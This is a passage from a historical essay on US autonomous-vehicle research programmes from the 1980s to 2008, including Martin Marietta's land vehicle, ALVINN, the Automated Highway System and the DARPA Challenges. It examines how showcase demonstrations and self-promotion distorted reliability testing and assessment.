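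Lowrie and colleagues, engineers on the project at Martin Marietta, warned in 1985 that unless research concentrated on general, long-range problems, the programme would become "shortsighted" and fail to develop what the later demonstrations required. Their warning is useful evidence because they had no reason to criticise their own project unfairly.

On 5 November 1987 the vehicle gave its most impressive formal demonstration, averaging 14 km/h and steering around plastic dustbins in the road. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. The best-known criticism came from Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, who praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He thought the milestones had no connection to the state of the research, so the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques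 that would get it through the next demonstration.

Kanade was not a neutral judge, because Carnegie Mellon had a rival vehicle. The shopping was also partly due to the late research contracts, which left Martin Marietta with little new vision software to use in 1985. But his description matches what the company's engineers had feared, and the panel's recommendations led DARPA to drop the milestones.

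The vehicle then became a full-time test bed, but few researchers came. Many preferred to collect images from its sensors and take them back to their laboratories. This weakens the argument that only the demonstrations had kept researchers away, although by then Carnegie Mellon and others had made their own arrangements. Running the test bed would have cost $3–4 million a year. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

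The Army was the intended customer, but nobody there was waiting for this particular vehicle, and the successful demonstrations did not win the Army over. Roland and Shiman say it showed little interest, and they mention an officer who complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. Their account may be a little harsh. Leighty and Lane describe a partnership between DARPA and the Army's tank command, and say soldiers had asked for robotic vehicles while the laboratories warned that the technology was immature.

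DARPA's contractors worked very differently with the customer for the naval application in the same programme. They set up a test system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers tried it under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, it could do in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken 15 hours. Roland and Shiman judge it the most successful of the three original applications. The comparison with the land vehicle is imperfect, because planning software is much easier to test safely than an eight-ton vehicle. But the naval work shows that a programme sold to Congress on the promise of applications by set dates could still pay for long trials in real use, if a customer wanted them.

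### Courses without surprises

Even the vehicle's best results came from favourable ground. In August 1987 it became the first robotic vehicle to cross open country using its own sensors, and trials continued for about a year. The vehicle steered around gullies, scrub oaks and rock outcrops over several kilometres. The smallest obstacles it could reliably detect were two to three feet high. The National Research Council found that the organisers had carefully chosen routes with no smaller obstacles, and warned that the reported speeds did not show how the vehicle would perform on unknown terrain.

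The organisers had a sensible reason for this, since an undetected boulder could have wrecked the vehicle or hurt someone. But even on ground selected to suit it, the vehicle completed only about 75 per cent of its cross-country runs. This is one of the few figures from the project that resembles a measure of reliability. The vehicle's speed was more respectable than it sounds, because a person driving a pickup truck over the same course managed only 10 km/h.

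The National Research Council also drew up a table of what the vehicle could do by the end of the project. Many entries are marked "NCD", for "no capacity demonstrated", including those for dirt roads, wet weather, darkness, smoke and other things that block the view, and obstacles 16 inches high or smaller. In some cases, NCD may mean only that nobody tested the vehicle, but for a buyer that would be nearly as bad as a failed test, because a military scout that can work only on dry days would be of limited use.

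DARPA and the Defense Department returned to the problem with Demo II, a programme that ran from 1992 to 1998 with the Army's full support. It also revolved around demonstrations, but these represented plausible scouting missions. The new vehicles could detect an eight-inch obstacle only from about six metres away, which limited them to about 3 mph. In some experiments the only obstacles were foam rocks 1.5 metres high, which allowed a speed of about 20 mph. The speeds reported from demonstrations therefore depended heavily on the obstacles the organisers chose. In 2002 the National Research Council wrote that most experiments on unknown terrain had yet to be done, and DARPA took them up only in its later races.

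### What the laboratories had missed

The project's supporters can point to the problems it uncovered. According to the Good Science Project, Ohlander accepted that the technology might be out of reach for his generation of researchers, but he thought a real test bed would expose the weaknesses in their methods and speed up the field.

Maryland's first road-finding program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. A second program handled only flat ground. A third handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Mud from heavy vehicles hid the edge of the tarmac. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface, causing the software to make errors. The engineers had hoped for one program that would work everywhere, but learned they would need several.

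Driving off the road taught engineers to ask whether the vehicle could safely cross a piece of ground at its current speed, rather than whether an object was in the way. The laser scanner registered a dense bush as an obstacle even though the vehicle could push through it, while a steep slope could be dangerous with nothing on it. The National Research Council also credited the project with showing the importance of a design that combines slow, deliberate route planning with fast reactions to sensor data. It thought the unmanned vehicles of 2002 would have performed worse without that design.

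These are substantial achievements, but most of them came from driving outdoors, which does not require an audience or a deadline. The first cross-country run, for example, happened when a team from Hughes, one of the contractors, visited Denver to test its planning software. The formal demonstration that November was on a road. But because of the deadlines, a complete vehicle was outdoors within nine months, and researchers left to themselves might have taken much longer. Carnegie Mellon's work gives some idea of what they would have done.

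### Navlab and ALVINN

Ohlander had doubted from the start that Martin Marietta would have time for experiments. He also wanted to see what a university could do "with a lot less money", so he paid Carnegie Mellon to work on road following with a small robot it already owned. In May 1985 the university proposed converting Chevrolet vans into mobile laboratories, at less than $1.2 million for the first two. Budget cuts left the university with one van, called Navlab, which was running by early 1986. Thorpe liked to say that it had onboard computers, onboard sensors and "onboard graduate students", who could fix a fault on the spot.

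Navlab had fewer deadlines than the Autonomous Land Vehicle, though the team demonstrated it to DARPA officials in November 1986. At first it moved at ten centimetres a second. Because the researchers did not have to reach a set speed each year, they could try slow but promising methods and wait for faster computers. Martin Marietta installed some of their software on the larger vehicle in Denver.

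However, the Carnegie Mellon researchers did not always test under harder conditions than Martin Marietta. Their earlier robot had trouble finding the edges of grey asphalt in a Pittsburgh park and sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, so they marked the road with masking tape. The costs are also hard to compare, because the price of the vans did not include the university's separate research contracts and Navlab never had to cross open country on a schedule.

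Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, made the breakthrough with ALVINN, a system that used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. He trained the network to produce the right steering for each camera image, rather than writing rules for recognising a road. The first version, in 1988, learned from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads and performed about as well as the university's hand-written software. Later the network learned from a person's driving, without being told which features of the image mattered.

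By 1991 ALVINN had driven at more than 80 km/h, according to the National Research Council. DARPA had set that speed as a goal for 1990, so the university reached it about a year late, using a technique that Roland and Shiman say the Strategic Computing program had discounted. ALVINN only followed roads, whereas the 1983 plan also required the vehicle to avoid obstacles. Speed alone was not a good measure of progress. In the late 1980s a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with a system that did not detect obstacles and could be confused by shadows or puddles.

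Cooper's promise of applications by set dates helped secure the money for both the Autonomous Land Vehicle and Navlab. Without it, Congress might not have funded Strategic Computing on this scale, and Ohlander would have had less to spend on a van. That makes it hard to argue that Navlab should have had all the money. Navlab's timing was also partly luck. Researchers had only recently found a practical way to train networks like ALVINN's, so even a more patient programme could not have used it a few years earlier. The stronger conclusion is that DARPA's division of the work gave the team with fewer public deadlines more room to try a method that nobody had planned for.

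ALVINN had reliability problems of its own. When Demo II's engineers tested it, networks trained on paved roads worked well on dirt roads, better than anyone had managed with hand-written rules. But one network trained on a road lined with tall grass had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

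## Promoting and judging in one body: the Automated Highway System, 1991–1998

ALVINN could already follow roads by itself when Congress passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act in 1991. The act told the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, with the goal of having a fully automated road or test track in operation by 1997. The four-sentence passage required research on how drivers would cope and equipment that fit existing cars as well as new ones, but it did not define "fully automated".

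The Department of Transportation therefore had to decide what would meet the goal. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), the department took the Act to mean a demonstration that would stimulate the public's imagination. The wording also allowed other choices, since a closed track on which engineers ran cars for years and recorded every failure would have been "an automated test track in operation" too. The department added its own larger aim of choosing a single design by 2002 as the basis for all later automated highways.

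Meanwhile, another part of the department, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was studying devices that warn drivers of a collision or brake for them in an emergency. The department was thus paying for two routes to the driverless car: adding features to ordinary cars and designing the whole road in advance.

Rodney Slater, the head of the Federal Highway Administration, announced the highway programme in October 1993. He promised safer and less stressful driving, new industries and civilian work for defence contractors, and said "we can, we will—we will—develop" the automated highway. The department's first studies of possible obstacles were still under way. None of the studies, which finished in 1994, questioned the goal, and some of the organisations that carried them out later joined the programme.

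### The consortium and its money

The department wanted the organisations that would eventually build automated highways to help design them. Two groups bid, and the one led by General Motors won, largely because of its prominent members. The National Automated Highway System Consortium began work in October 1994 with nine core members:

- General Motors, Delco Electronics and Hughes Electronics, for vehicles and communications
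- Bechtel, Parsons Brinckerhoff and the California Department of Transportation, for roads
- Lockheed Martin, for putting the parts together
- Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley, for robotics and vehicle control

The General Accounting Office's *Surface Transportation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the consortium's seven-year budget at $202 million, of which the government would pay up to 80 per cent. By 1997 the department had committed about $72 million to the programme, with $14 million going to the early studies and $58 million to the consortium. The consortium's members had committed about $19 million of their own.

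The $650 million that Smithsonian Magazine gives for driverless cars was authorised for intelligent transport as a whole. The Transportation Research Board says the department set aside about a tenth of its intelligent transport research budget for the automated highway. A tenth of $650 million is $65 million, close to the auditors' figure.

The money also came late. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, complain that Congress did not fund research on automated highways until 1995, yet the department wanted its demonstration in 1997. (Chuck Thorpe and Dean Pomerleau had worked on Navlab and ALVINN.) The complaint is slightly unfair, since the early studies had money in 1993 and 1994, but those studies consisted of workshops, simulations and literature reviews. The consortium had less than three years to put working vehicles on a road,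 and federal funding fell short of the plan in two of those years.

### Four days on Interstate 15

Demo '97 took place from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes north of San Diego, separated from the rest of the motorway by concrete barriers. More than 500 officials and other guests attended the opening, according to the consortium's press release, The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997). About 3,500 people came in all. The organisers ran 21 automated vehicles, including two city buses and a truck, in seven scenarios. Ohio State University returned to the field with a radar-reflective strip that cars could follow, and Toyota showed how warning devices might develop into full automation.

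Berkeley's scenario was a platoon, a line of eight Buicks driving 6.5 metres apart at motorway speed. Workers had sealed magnets into holes drilled every 1.4 metres along the road. Sensors under the bumpers measured each car's distance from the magnets, and the steering corrected any deviation. Because a magnet can be installed with either pole facing up, a row of them can also encode simple information, such as an upcoming bend. Each car measured the gap ahead by radar, and the lead car broadcast its movements to the others 50 times a second. When the second car sent a request to change lanes, the platoon opened up to let it out and then closed again. The car later rejoined at the back.

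A short gap sounds dangerous, but Berkeley's engineers argued that it could make driving safer. If one car suddenly brakes harder than the car behind it, the two collide before they have built up much difference in speed. Assuming the car behind does not react further:

impact speed = √(2 × difference in braking × gap)

For a braking difference of 5 metres per second per second, the cars collide at about 11 km/h from a one-metre gap, 29 km/h from a 6.5-metre gap and 80 km/h from a 50-metre gap, though at 50 metres the second car would normally have time to brake. The consortium examined this argument in computer models because testing it in the demonstration would have required a serious failure in a car carrying guests. In most conditions, platooned cars collided more often than automated cars that cooperated at longer distances, but fewer of their collisions were at high speed.

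Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, which it called free agents, did not need magnets. A camera behind the mirror filmed the road, and a program called RALPH converted the image into a view from above. RALPH then searched for the curve along which the edges were sharpest. The curve could be a painted line, a joint in the pavement or the edge of the shoulder. This flexibility was useful in California, where motorways marked their lanes with raised dots. Radar and laser sensors detected other vehicles and obstacles.

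The organisers had arranged most of what the vehicles met on the road.

| Task | What the vehicles did | What the organisers arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | Followed magnets, a reflective strip or a camera image | Lanes with no ordinary traffic |
| Changing lanes | Checked their sensors, then moved over | Timing that left the next lane clear when a vehicle needed it |
| Avoiding an obstacle | Carnegie Mellon's car steered around an orange plastic barrel and warned the vehicles behind by radio | The barrel; Berkeley's platoon did not demonstrate obstacle detection |
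| Stopping for a blocked lane | Carnegie Mellon's car braked to a halt, and so did those behind | Simulated traffic in the next lane, so that the car had to stop |

Thorpe and colleagues report 588 automated runs and 4,468 automated miles, including trial runs. These totals seem to be calculated from the timetable. Each of the 21 vehicles had 28 runs, which makes 588, and multiplying by 7.6 miles gives 4,468. If so, the mileage counts the full distance of every run as automated, although Carnegie Mellon's vehicles started each run under manual control. The totals also omit interventions, although every free agent had a safety driver who could overpower the steering motor.

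The same paper describes a less glamorous project, Westrack, at a test centre in Nevada. Four trucks, each pulling three trailers, drove around a 2.9-kilometre oval to wear out samples of asphalt. The work was tedious and dangerous for people, so engineers made the trucks follow a buried cable. The trucks covered more than 800,000 kilometres, over 100 times the automated distance of the demonstration, and revealed faults that a four-day event would not have found. Where workers had laid the cable slightly out of line, the trucks wobbled at the same spot on every lap until they wore grooves in the road. The flexing asphalt also dragged the cable along its conduit until it snapped. Westrack was arguably closer to the Act's "automated test track" than anything in San Diego, and it ran for a long time because people needed the results, as they had with the Nebraska traffic counter of 1957.

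The demonstration nevertheless impressed the people responsible for the programme. Dick Bishop, the federal manager of the research, told an audience the next day that the event had shown that "automated driving is do-able" (Bishop, 1997, *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation*). He also called full automation in designated lanes by 2005 a definite possibility, and said he would not have called it that before the demonstration. Yet the vehicles had mostly done what their builders had planned, so it is hard to see what Bishop had learned about the remaining obstacles. Steve Shladover, another speaker, warned against underestimating the software, especially for detecting pedestrians.

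The consortium planned to have a prototype ready for testing by 2002, but The Independent reported that the system would be "up and running" by then.

### How the two roles conflicted

The department had asked the consortium to assess several kinds of automated highway, including their cost, safety and effects on society. It had also asked for publicity and outreach to build support for the idea. The Transportation Research Board's committee of 15 experts concluded that these two jobs conflicted and that combining them had damaged the consortium's analysis.

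Combining promotion and assessment can distort how findings are reported, even if nobody lies. Suppose a study finds that an automated motorway would send extra traffic into nearby streets. A neutral assessor would report that prominently, but a promoter who needs the city to agree to the road has reason to call it a matter for further study and begin the summary with the time saved on the motorway. If the same staff do both jobs, every unwelcome finding makes their promotional work harder. Several members of the consortium also stood to win contracts if the system went ahead. The consortium took its main decisions by consensus, so changing course was slow. The department was both a member and the overseer.

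The committee's clearest evidence concerns a two-day workshop on land use. The consortium reported that the experts there had concluded that automated highways would have minimal impact on land use, but the committee found no such conclusion, and no sign of a consensus, in the workshop's draft record. The consortium also said that automated highways would raise much the same legal and environmental issues as ordinary ones, a claim the committee considered "highly conjectural".

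It was similarly selective about fuel. A study for the consortium estimated that platoons would use up to 25 per cent less fuel per mile, but the consortium did not report how total fuel use would change if easier driving led people to travel further.

A less clear example is the consortium's decision to keep open the option of automated cars sharing lanes with ordinary traffic. Its models suggested that automated cars would do little for capacity or safety in shared lanes, but state officials disliked the cost of separate ones. The committee took the decision as a sign that the need for support had outweighed the findings. The decision may also have been reasonable caution about early models, which left out trucks and had no exits between the start and end of the road.

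The committee did not have time for a full technical review, and the department that paid for its work was already changing direction. But the committee also criticised the department, and it based its account of the workshop on a comparison of documents. An outside check would have been practical at the time, because the National Research Council had already reviewed another partnership between government and car makers, on fuel-efficient vehicles, three times. Independent evaluation of AI companies is meant to address a similar conflict.

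The committee blamed the programme's failure only partly on this conflict. It also doubted that any consortium could have chosen one national design in seven years, with so many technical and political questions unresolved. The conflict helps explain why the consortium was slow to recognise this. At a 1996 workshop in Minneapolis, participants were more interested in whether automated highways were worth having than in which kind was best, but the consortium's job was to choose a kind.

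The demonstration took about 15 per cent of the consortium's spending over three years, which complicates the claim that promises divert money into shows. The rest went to other work, including models, component technology and workshops. The committee nevertheless found that the demonstration had taken attention away from harder questions, and that the reliability of fully automated systems had "not received significant research attention". Research on drivers, which the Act had required, also suffered. Honeywell did a three-year study, but it had finished most of the work before the consortium started, and the designs then changed.

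### The money moves before the demonstration

The programme lost its funding despite a successful demonstration, which suggests that funders did not mainly reward such successes. Thorpe and colleagues say the work was on schedule and within budget, and that people widely regarded the event as an outstanding success. But the department had begun to reconsider the programme by January 1997, seven months before the demonstration. That December it told the consortium that all funding would end by 30 September 1998.

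Officials gave the General Accounting Office two main reasons for ending the program. The first was that hardly anyone in the administration, particularly in its budget office, would support research with no benefits for 20 or 30 years. The second was that state highway agencies, local planners and environmental groups had shown little enthusiasm. The states were already short of money to maintain ordinary roads. A temporary extension of the 1991 Act then left the department short of research funds, which hastened the program's end.

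The department turned to collision warnings and other aids for drivers, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated could prevent about 1 million of the 6.4 million crashes in the United States each year. The automated highway could not easily match that. It would probably have been built first on urban Interstates, which carried nearly 15 per cent of the country's traffic but had only 5 per cent of its fatal crashes. One early study estimated that automation would prevent between 26 and 85 per cent of crashes there. Even if it prevented 85 per cent of the fatal ones, the national total of fatal crashes would fall by only about 4 per cent. Automated highways also promised extra capacity, but they would have needed a great deal of new equipment to provide it.

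This looks like good evidence against the idea that promises steer money away from safety. Officials chose a plainer way to prevent crashes over a famous vision, and a well-attended demonstration did not change their minds. However, the department was to some extent exchanging a distant promise for a nearer one, because the estimate of 1 million crashes was also a forecast and depended on most drivers having devices that engineers had not finished testing.

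The original timetable suggests a less favourable interpretation. The consortium was supposed to hold its demonstration, then choose a design, and then test a prototype's steering, braking and response to malfunctions. The government paid for the demonstration but stopped funding the programme before the tests. This could have happened without anyone preferring demonstrations to reliability, because the demonstration was scheduled early and the tests late in a programme that depended on politicians' patience.

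The auditors were also worried about long-term research. The automated highway had been the main long-term project in the department's intelligent transport programme, and experts had said in 1996 that the department was already doing too little such work. The department replied that driver aids were "stepping stones" to full automation. Thorpe and colleagues accepted that the new priorities would produce useful research but thought that warnings alone could achieve only limited results. They were not neutral, having just lost much of their funding, but their argument is reasonable because a warning still relies on the driver to respond.

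The first account better fits the reasons officials gave, since they wanted results within a decade and do not seem to have given the demonstration much weight. It is less certain how much reliability research the decision prevented. Tests of magnets and platoons would have taught engineers about a kind of road that the states did not want and today's driverless taxis do not need. Further work on Carnegie Mellon's free agents, which carried their own sensors and could share the road with human drivers, would probably have been more useful.

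### What the successor achieved

Congress authorised the new programme, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, in 1998. The programme started from how people actually crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative* (2000), a business plan, reports that rear-end collisions, intersection collisions and cars leaving the road made up almost 70 per cent of crashes. It sets out a separate research programme for each of these and for five other problems, such as drowsy drivers and poor visibility. Car makers would develop most of the products. The government would write performance requirements, devise test procedures and measure the benefits, so assessment was now a central part of its job.

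According to the plan, companies would sell some of these devices anyway, but the programme might produce better ones sooner. That makes it hard to credit the initiative with the collision warnings that later became common in cars.

The department's final report, *Saving lives through advanced vehicle safety technology*, says the initiative also led to several new programmes. One combined separate crash warnings into a single system and cost $32 million between 2005 and 2010, according to the Volpe Center's *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System (IVBSS)*. The researchers lent equipped cars to 108 volunteers in Michigan (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Source References*). Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report*, found that drivers drifted out of their lane 14.6 times per 100 miles without the warnings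 and 7.6 times with them.

This measures how often something goes wrong in ordinary driving, which the automated highway programme never measured for its own vehicles. It is not a measure of crashes, because most lane departures are harmless. The test was also too small to show whether the warnings prevented accidents. Eight drivers said the system had saved them from a crash, but they could not know what would have happened without it.

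The programme also had a separate evaluation, *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam et al., 2011). This was a clear improvement on a consortium that assessed its own proposals, but the separation was incomplete because the evaluators worked at the Volpe Center, which is part of the Department of Transportation and had helped manage the programme from the start.

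## Competing for a prize: the DARPA Grand Challenges, 2004–2007

In March 2000, eighteen months after funding for the automated highway ended, John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a third of the US military's aircraft and vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. According to Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, Warner admitted that the services would be starting from scratch but thought that "laying down a marker" would push them along. In May the committee set separate goals for a third of long-range strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. It also added $246.3 million to the defence bill for work on both.

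The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) presented this partly as a lesson of the previous year's air war over Kosovo, which may explain the interest in aircraft. Warner's account suggests there was little earlier work on ground vehicles to build on, so the promise probably explains their funding better than any technical advance does.

The law that Congress passed in October 2000 called for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a tank steered by radio would have met the 2015 goal, though people often describe it as a promise of vehicles that drive themselves. Even with remote control allowed, the Army missed the target by a wide margin. Heidi Shyu, its head of acquisition, called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found ground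 robots useful for a few jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015), a press release, the head of Kairos Autonomi insisted that the technology already existed, but the company sold this kind of equipment and had a commercial interest in the claim.

The goal had more effect at DARPA. Congress had given the agency the power to award cash prizes for research with military uses, and in 2003, after consulting military leaders, DARPA chose to use it for autonomous ground vehicles. DARPA justified the choice in a report to Congress by quoting the 2015 goal (DARPA, 2006).

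### How the prize worked

Under a research contract, an agency pays a chosen team in advance and hopes for a result. With a prize, the agency names the result it wants, lets almost anyone try for it and pays only if somebody succeeds, so the entrants bear most of the cost and risk.

In 2005 DARPA offered $2 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course in under ten hours, with nothing for second place. Each team leader had to be a US citizen. Teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract, and could use government test ranges or software only if every other team could too. Vehicles could weigh up to 20 tons and had to drive themselves from start to finish, with no people or animals on board.

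Besides the prize, DARPA spent about $7.8 million, or four-fifths of its total, on staging the competition, including leases on 30 pickup trucks, wildlife surveys and a radio network across 500 square miles of desert. The teams paid for their own vehicles. Stanford University's team had about 50 members and backing from Volkswagen, Red Bull, Android and the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, many working in their own time. If each gave the equivalent of three months, the total would be 250 years of skilled work, most of it free to DARPA.

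This was a bargain for the agency, but it makes it harder to work out what the money bought. DARPA's accounts show spending almost entirely on a demonstration, because the teams' budgets covered most of the research and testing.

With 195 applicants and a permit for only 25 vehicles on the route, DARPA needed several rounds of selection.

| Stage in 2005 | What the teams did | Teams taking part |
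|---|---|---|
| Application | Applied by February | 195 |
| Video | Sent five minutes of film of the vehicle | 136 |
| Site visit | Ran a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles three times | 118 |
| Qualifying event | Ran a 2.5-mile course repeatedly over eight days | 43 |
| Race | Ran 132 miles once | 23 |

Five of the 23 starters finished, four of them within ten hours.

The qualifying event came closest to a test of reliability, because each vehicle tried the same course at least three times. The course included a narrow gate, a steep slope and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite positioning. Of the 43 teams, 23 finished at least one run, but only five completed all three. Three runs are too few to estimate any one vehicle's failure rate, but the combined results show that most of the vehicles could not finish the course consistently.

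DARPA used the qualifying results only to choose the starters and set their order. A team that had failed most of its qualifying runs could still win the $2 million prize, and a team that lost the race by a minute could get nothing, however well it had qualified. The rules also left out many things an army would want to know about a vehicle, such as whether it could repeat the journey the next day or how it would behave near soldiers on foot.

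### Seven miles, then 132

The first race, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for crossing 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles took part. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. Carnegie Mellon's entry went farthest, covering about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast.

*Scientific American* nevertheless called the race "a resounding success", in a passage that DARPA quoted to Congress. The magazine's main reason was that more than 100 teams had applied, when the agency had expected perhaps half a dozen. That was an achievement, because attracting new people was one of DARPA's aims. But no team came close to finishing, and it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure by the magazine's standard. DARPA announced a second race the day after the first.

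The 2005 course, in southern Nevada, had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, over 50 utility poles close to the road, and a steep, narrow descent near the end with a sheer drop on one side. Stanford's car, Stanley, overtook one of Carnegie Mellon's two entries near the 100-mile mark. It finished in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's other entry. A Louisiana insurance company entered the vehicle that finished fourth.

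Nineteen months earlier, the best vehicle had completed 5 per cent of the route. The improvement was too large for differences in course difficulty to explain, although the 2004 course had some very sharp hairpins near the start.

The other 18 vehicles get less attention. The median starter covered 26 miles. Mojavaton was the first vehicle to try the qualifying course and completed it at the first attempt, which DARPA took as a sign of how far the field had advanced. It went only 23 miles in the race. The 23 vehicles drove about 1,112 miles in total, with one dropout for every 62 miles. No army could run a convoy that lost trucks at that rate, though the best vehicles were clearly more reliable.

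To prevent rehearsal, DARPA closed the area to teams in July and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start. But it also made the task easier by preparing the route, keeping other traffic off it, and setting a speed for each section, from 10 to 40 mph. It gave the vehicles a list of closely spaced points to follow, so they did not have to choose their own route.

A pickup truck followed every vehicle, and its crew could stop the vehicle by remote control if a dangerous situation was developing. Running a driverless 15-ton truck without this safeguard would have been irresponsible. But because a timely stop could prevent a crash, anyone judging the vehicles' safety would want to know how often the crews intervened. The results that DARPA sent to Congress list every vehicle's distance and the five finishers' average speeds, but not how often the crews stopped a vehicle.

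TerraMax, a 15-ton truck built by the Oshkosh Truck Corporation, was still about 50 miles from the finish at sunset. DARPA stopped it overnight for the safety of the crew following it and let it continue in the morning. The agency described the run as the first recorded case of a ground vehicle operating autonomously for more than 24 hours, although TerraMax had spent the night parked with its engine running.

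### What the race rewarded

The DARPA report argues that a race is a good way to encourage reliability because the format "emphasizes full-system integration and reliable performance at realistic speeds". A laboratory can publish an improvement to one sensor or algorithm without testing whether the rest of the machine works, but in a seven-hour race a loose cable can end the run as surely as a bad software decision. A car that broke down every 20 miles on average would almost never have finished.

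The prize was for finishing once, but it led Stanford's team to spend a large part of its effort on finding faults, which DARPA did not require. The team had a complete prototype driving in December 2004, ten months before the race, and then drove it for many hundreds of miles. It had separate groups build and test the car.

The speed limits also helped. A vehicle driving at the limit throughout would have taken about six hours, less than an hour faster than Stanley. Reckless driving could therefore save teams little time, and it risked getting their vehicles stuck, which would have been a much greater setback.

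The teams had reason to make their vehicles reliable only on the kind of route that DARPA had announced. Stanford's stated goal was to finish the 2005 race within the time limit. Building a car that could recognise pedestrians or drive at night would not have helped Stanford win the prize.

DARPA also wanted to change opinions about autonomous vehicles, an aim that had little to do with measuring their reliability. It told Congress that a successful demonstration "could shift perceptions within the technical and operational communities", and it called media coverage an essential part of the programme's impact. In December 2005 it displayed the five finishers in the Pentagon's inner courtyard, without the 18 vehicles that had broken down or got lost.

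The report says the finishers had conclusively demonstrated that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful distances and speeds. It also acknowledges that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", particularly around soldiers and in cities. These statements are consistent, since the first is about what the vehicles could do and the second is about whether they could be relied on to do it safely. But the sight of five finishers parked in a courtyard publicized the first point much more effectively than the second.

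### Traffic rules in Victorville

DARPA addressed part of the gap in its next competition, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007. Eleven vehicles had six hours to complete a 60-mile course on a closed air force base in Victorville, California. They had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions among other robots and cars with human drivers.

The scoring also changed, so a team could no longer win on speed alone. According to DARPA (2014), points depended on both the time taken and the ability to follow California's driving rules. A prize can therefore reward careful behaviour if its designers include it in the scoring and assign observers to assess it. Six vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon's team won the $2 million first prize, Stanford's won $1 million, and Virginia Tech's won $500,000.

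The vehicles from Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collided at low speed. Cornell's car kept stopping and starting, and MIT's software treated it as a stationary obstacle and cut back in front of it. Both cars went on to finish. The fault arose from the way the two machines reacted to each other, so sending a single robot across an empty desert could not have revealed it.

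By this stage DARPA funded development as well as offering prizes. It gave 11 selected teams $1 million each to develop their vehicles, and the $11 million total was about three times the value of the prizes. City driving may have been too expensive for teams to attempt at their own risk. The test was still a single day's driving, with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

### Tests that nobody could rehearse

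While planning its races, DARPA was also funding a very different kind of test, a three-year programme called PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) that ended in 2004. A group independent of the developers ran its six experiments. The teams learned very little about each course in advance, and the people operating the vehicles could not see the ground until testing was over.

The testers measured level of autonomy, success in reaching set points along the route, failure rate, speed and use of radio bandwidth, according to *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments* (Kelly, Stentz and colleagues, 2004). Bandwidth matters because a vehicle that constantly exchanges data with its operator may be doing little of the driving itself.

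*The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) reports 296 runs covering 130 kilometres in 110 hours. Over the programme, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22, and the data sent to the vehicles per kilometre fell by a factor of 46. By the end, the most reliable system typically crossed desert at 66 centimetres a second and drove itself for 90 per cent of the distance.

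These figures are hardly comparable with Stanley's because the tasks were so different. Stanley followed a marked route along roads and trails, while the PerceptOR vehicles had to find their own way between widely spaced points, over ground that the testers had filled with difficulties. Their speed of 66 centimetres a second, about 1.5 mph, was a thirteenth of Stanley's average. The average PerceptOR run was only 440 metres, and all 296 together would not have covered the route of the 2005 race.

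The tests also showed why vehicles failed. Larry Jackel, a DARPA manager, summarised the findings in a 2004 talk, *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. The vehicles did well in open country and even in tall grass, but thickets and fallen logs often defeated them. They sometimes missed real hazards such as ditches, and sometimes would not cross a shallow puddle or a patch of tall weeds. Their sensors could measure distances only to about 100 feet, so they drove into dead ends that a person would have noticed earlier. Jackel compared them unfavourably with a pet dog, Ben, who ran about five times faster without using a laser.

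Researchers had been writing special software for each obstacle they expected, and Jackel doubted that this approach could cover everything a vehicle might meet. DARPA therefore started a second programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), which ran from 2004 to 2008. It gave eight teams identical robots the size of a shopping trolley. About once a month, each team sent its software to a government group, which tested it on the government's own robots on a course the team had never seen.

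Courses vary in difficulty, so the testers also ran standard software left over from PerceptOR and compared every team's speed with that. To stay in the programme, a team had to beat the standard software by 10 per cent, a threshold set low to leave room for risky ideas. The teams were not competing for limited places, so they had little reason to hide their code from each other. By the end, average speeds had roughly tripled.

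LAGR had weaknesses too. It measured speed rather than failures, and its robots, which had a top speed of 3 mph and ran on a 100-metre course, were very different from military trucks. Some teams found that the monthly tests distracted them from long-term work, even though the tests had no audience. Researchers on the Autonomous Land Vehicle had made a similar complaint about demonstrations.

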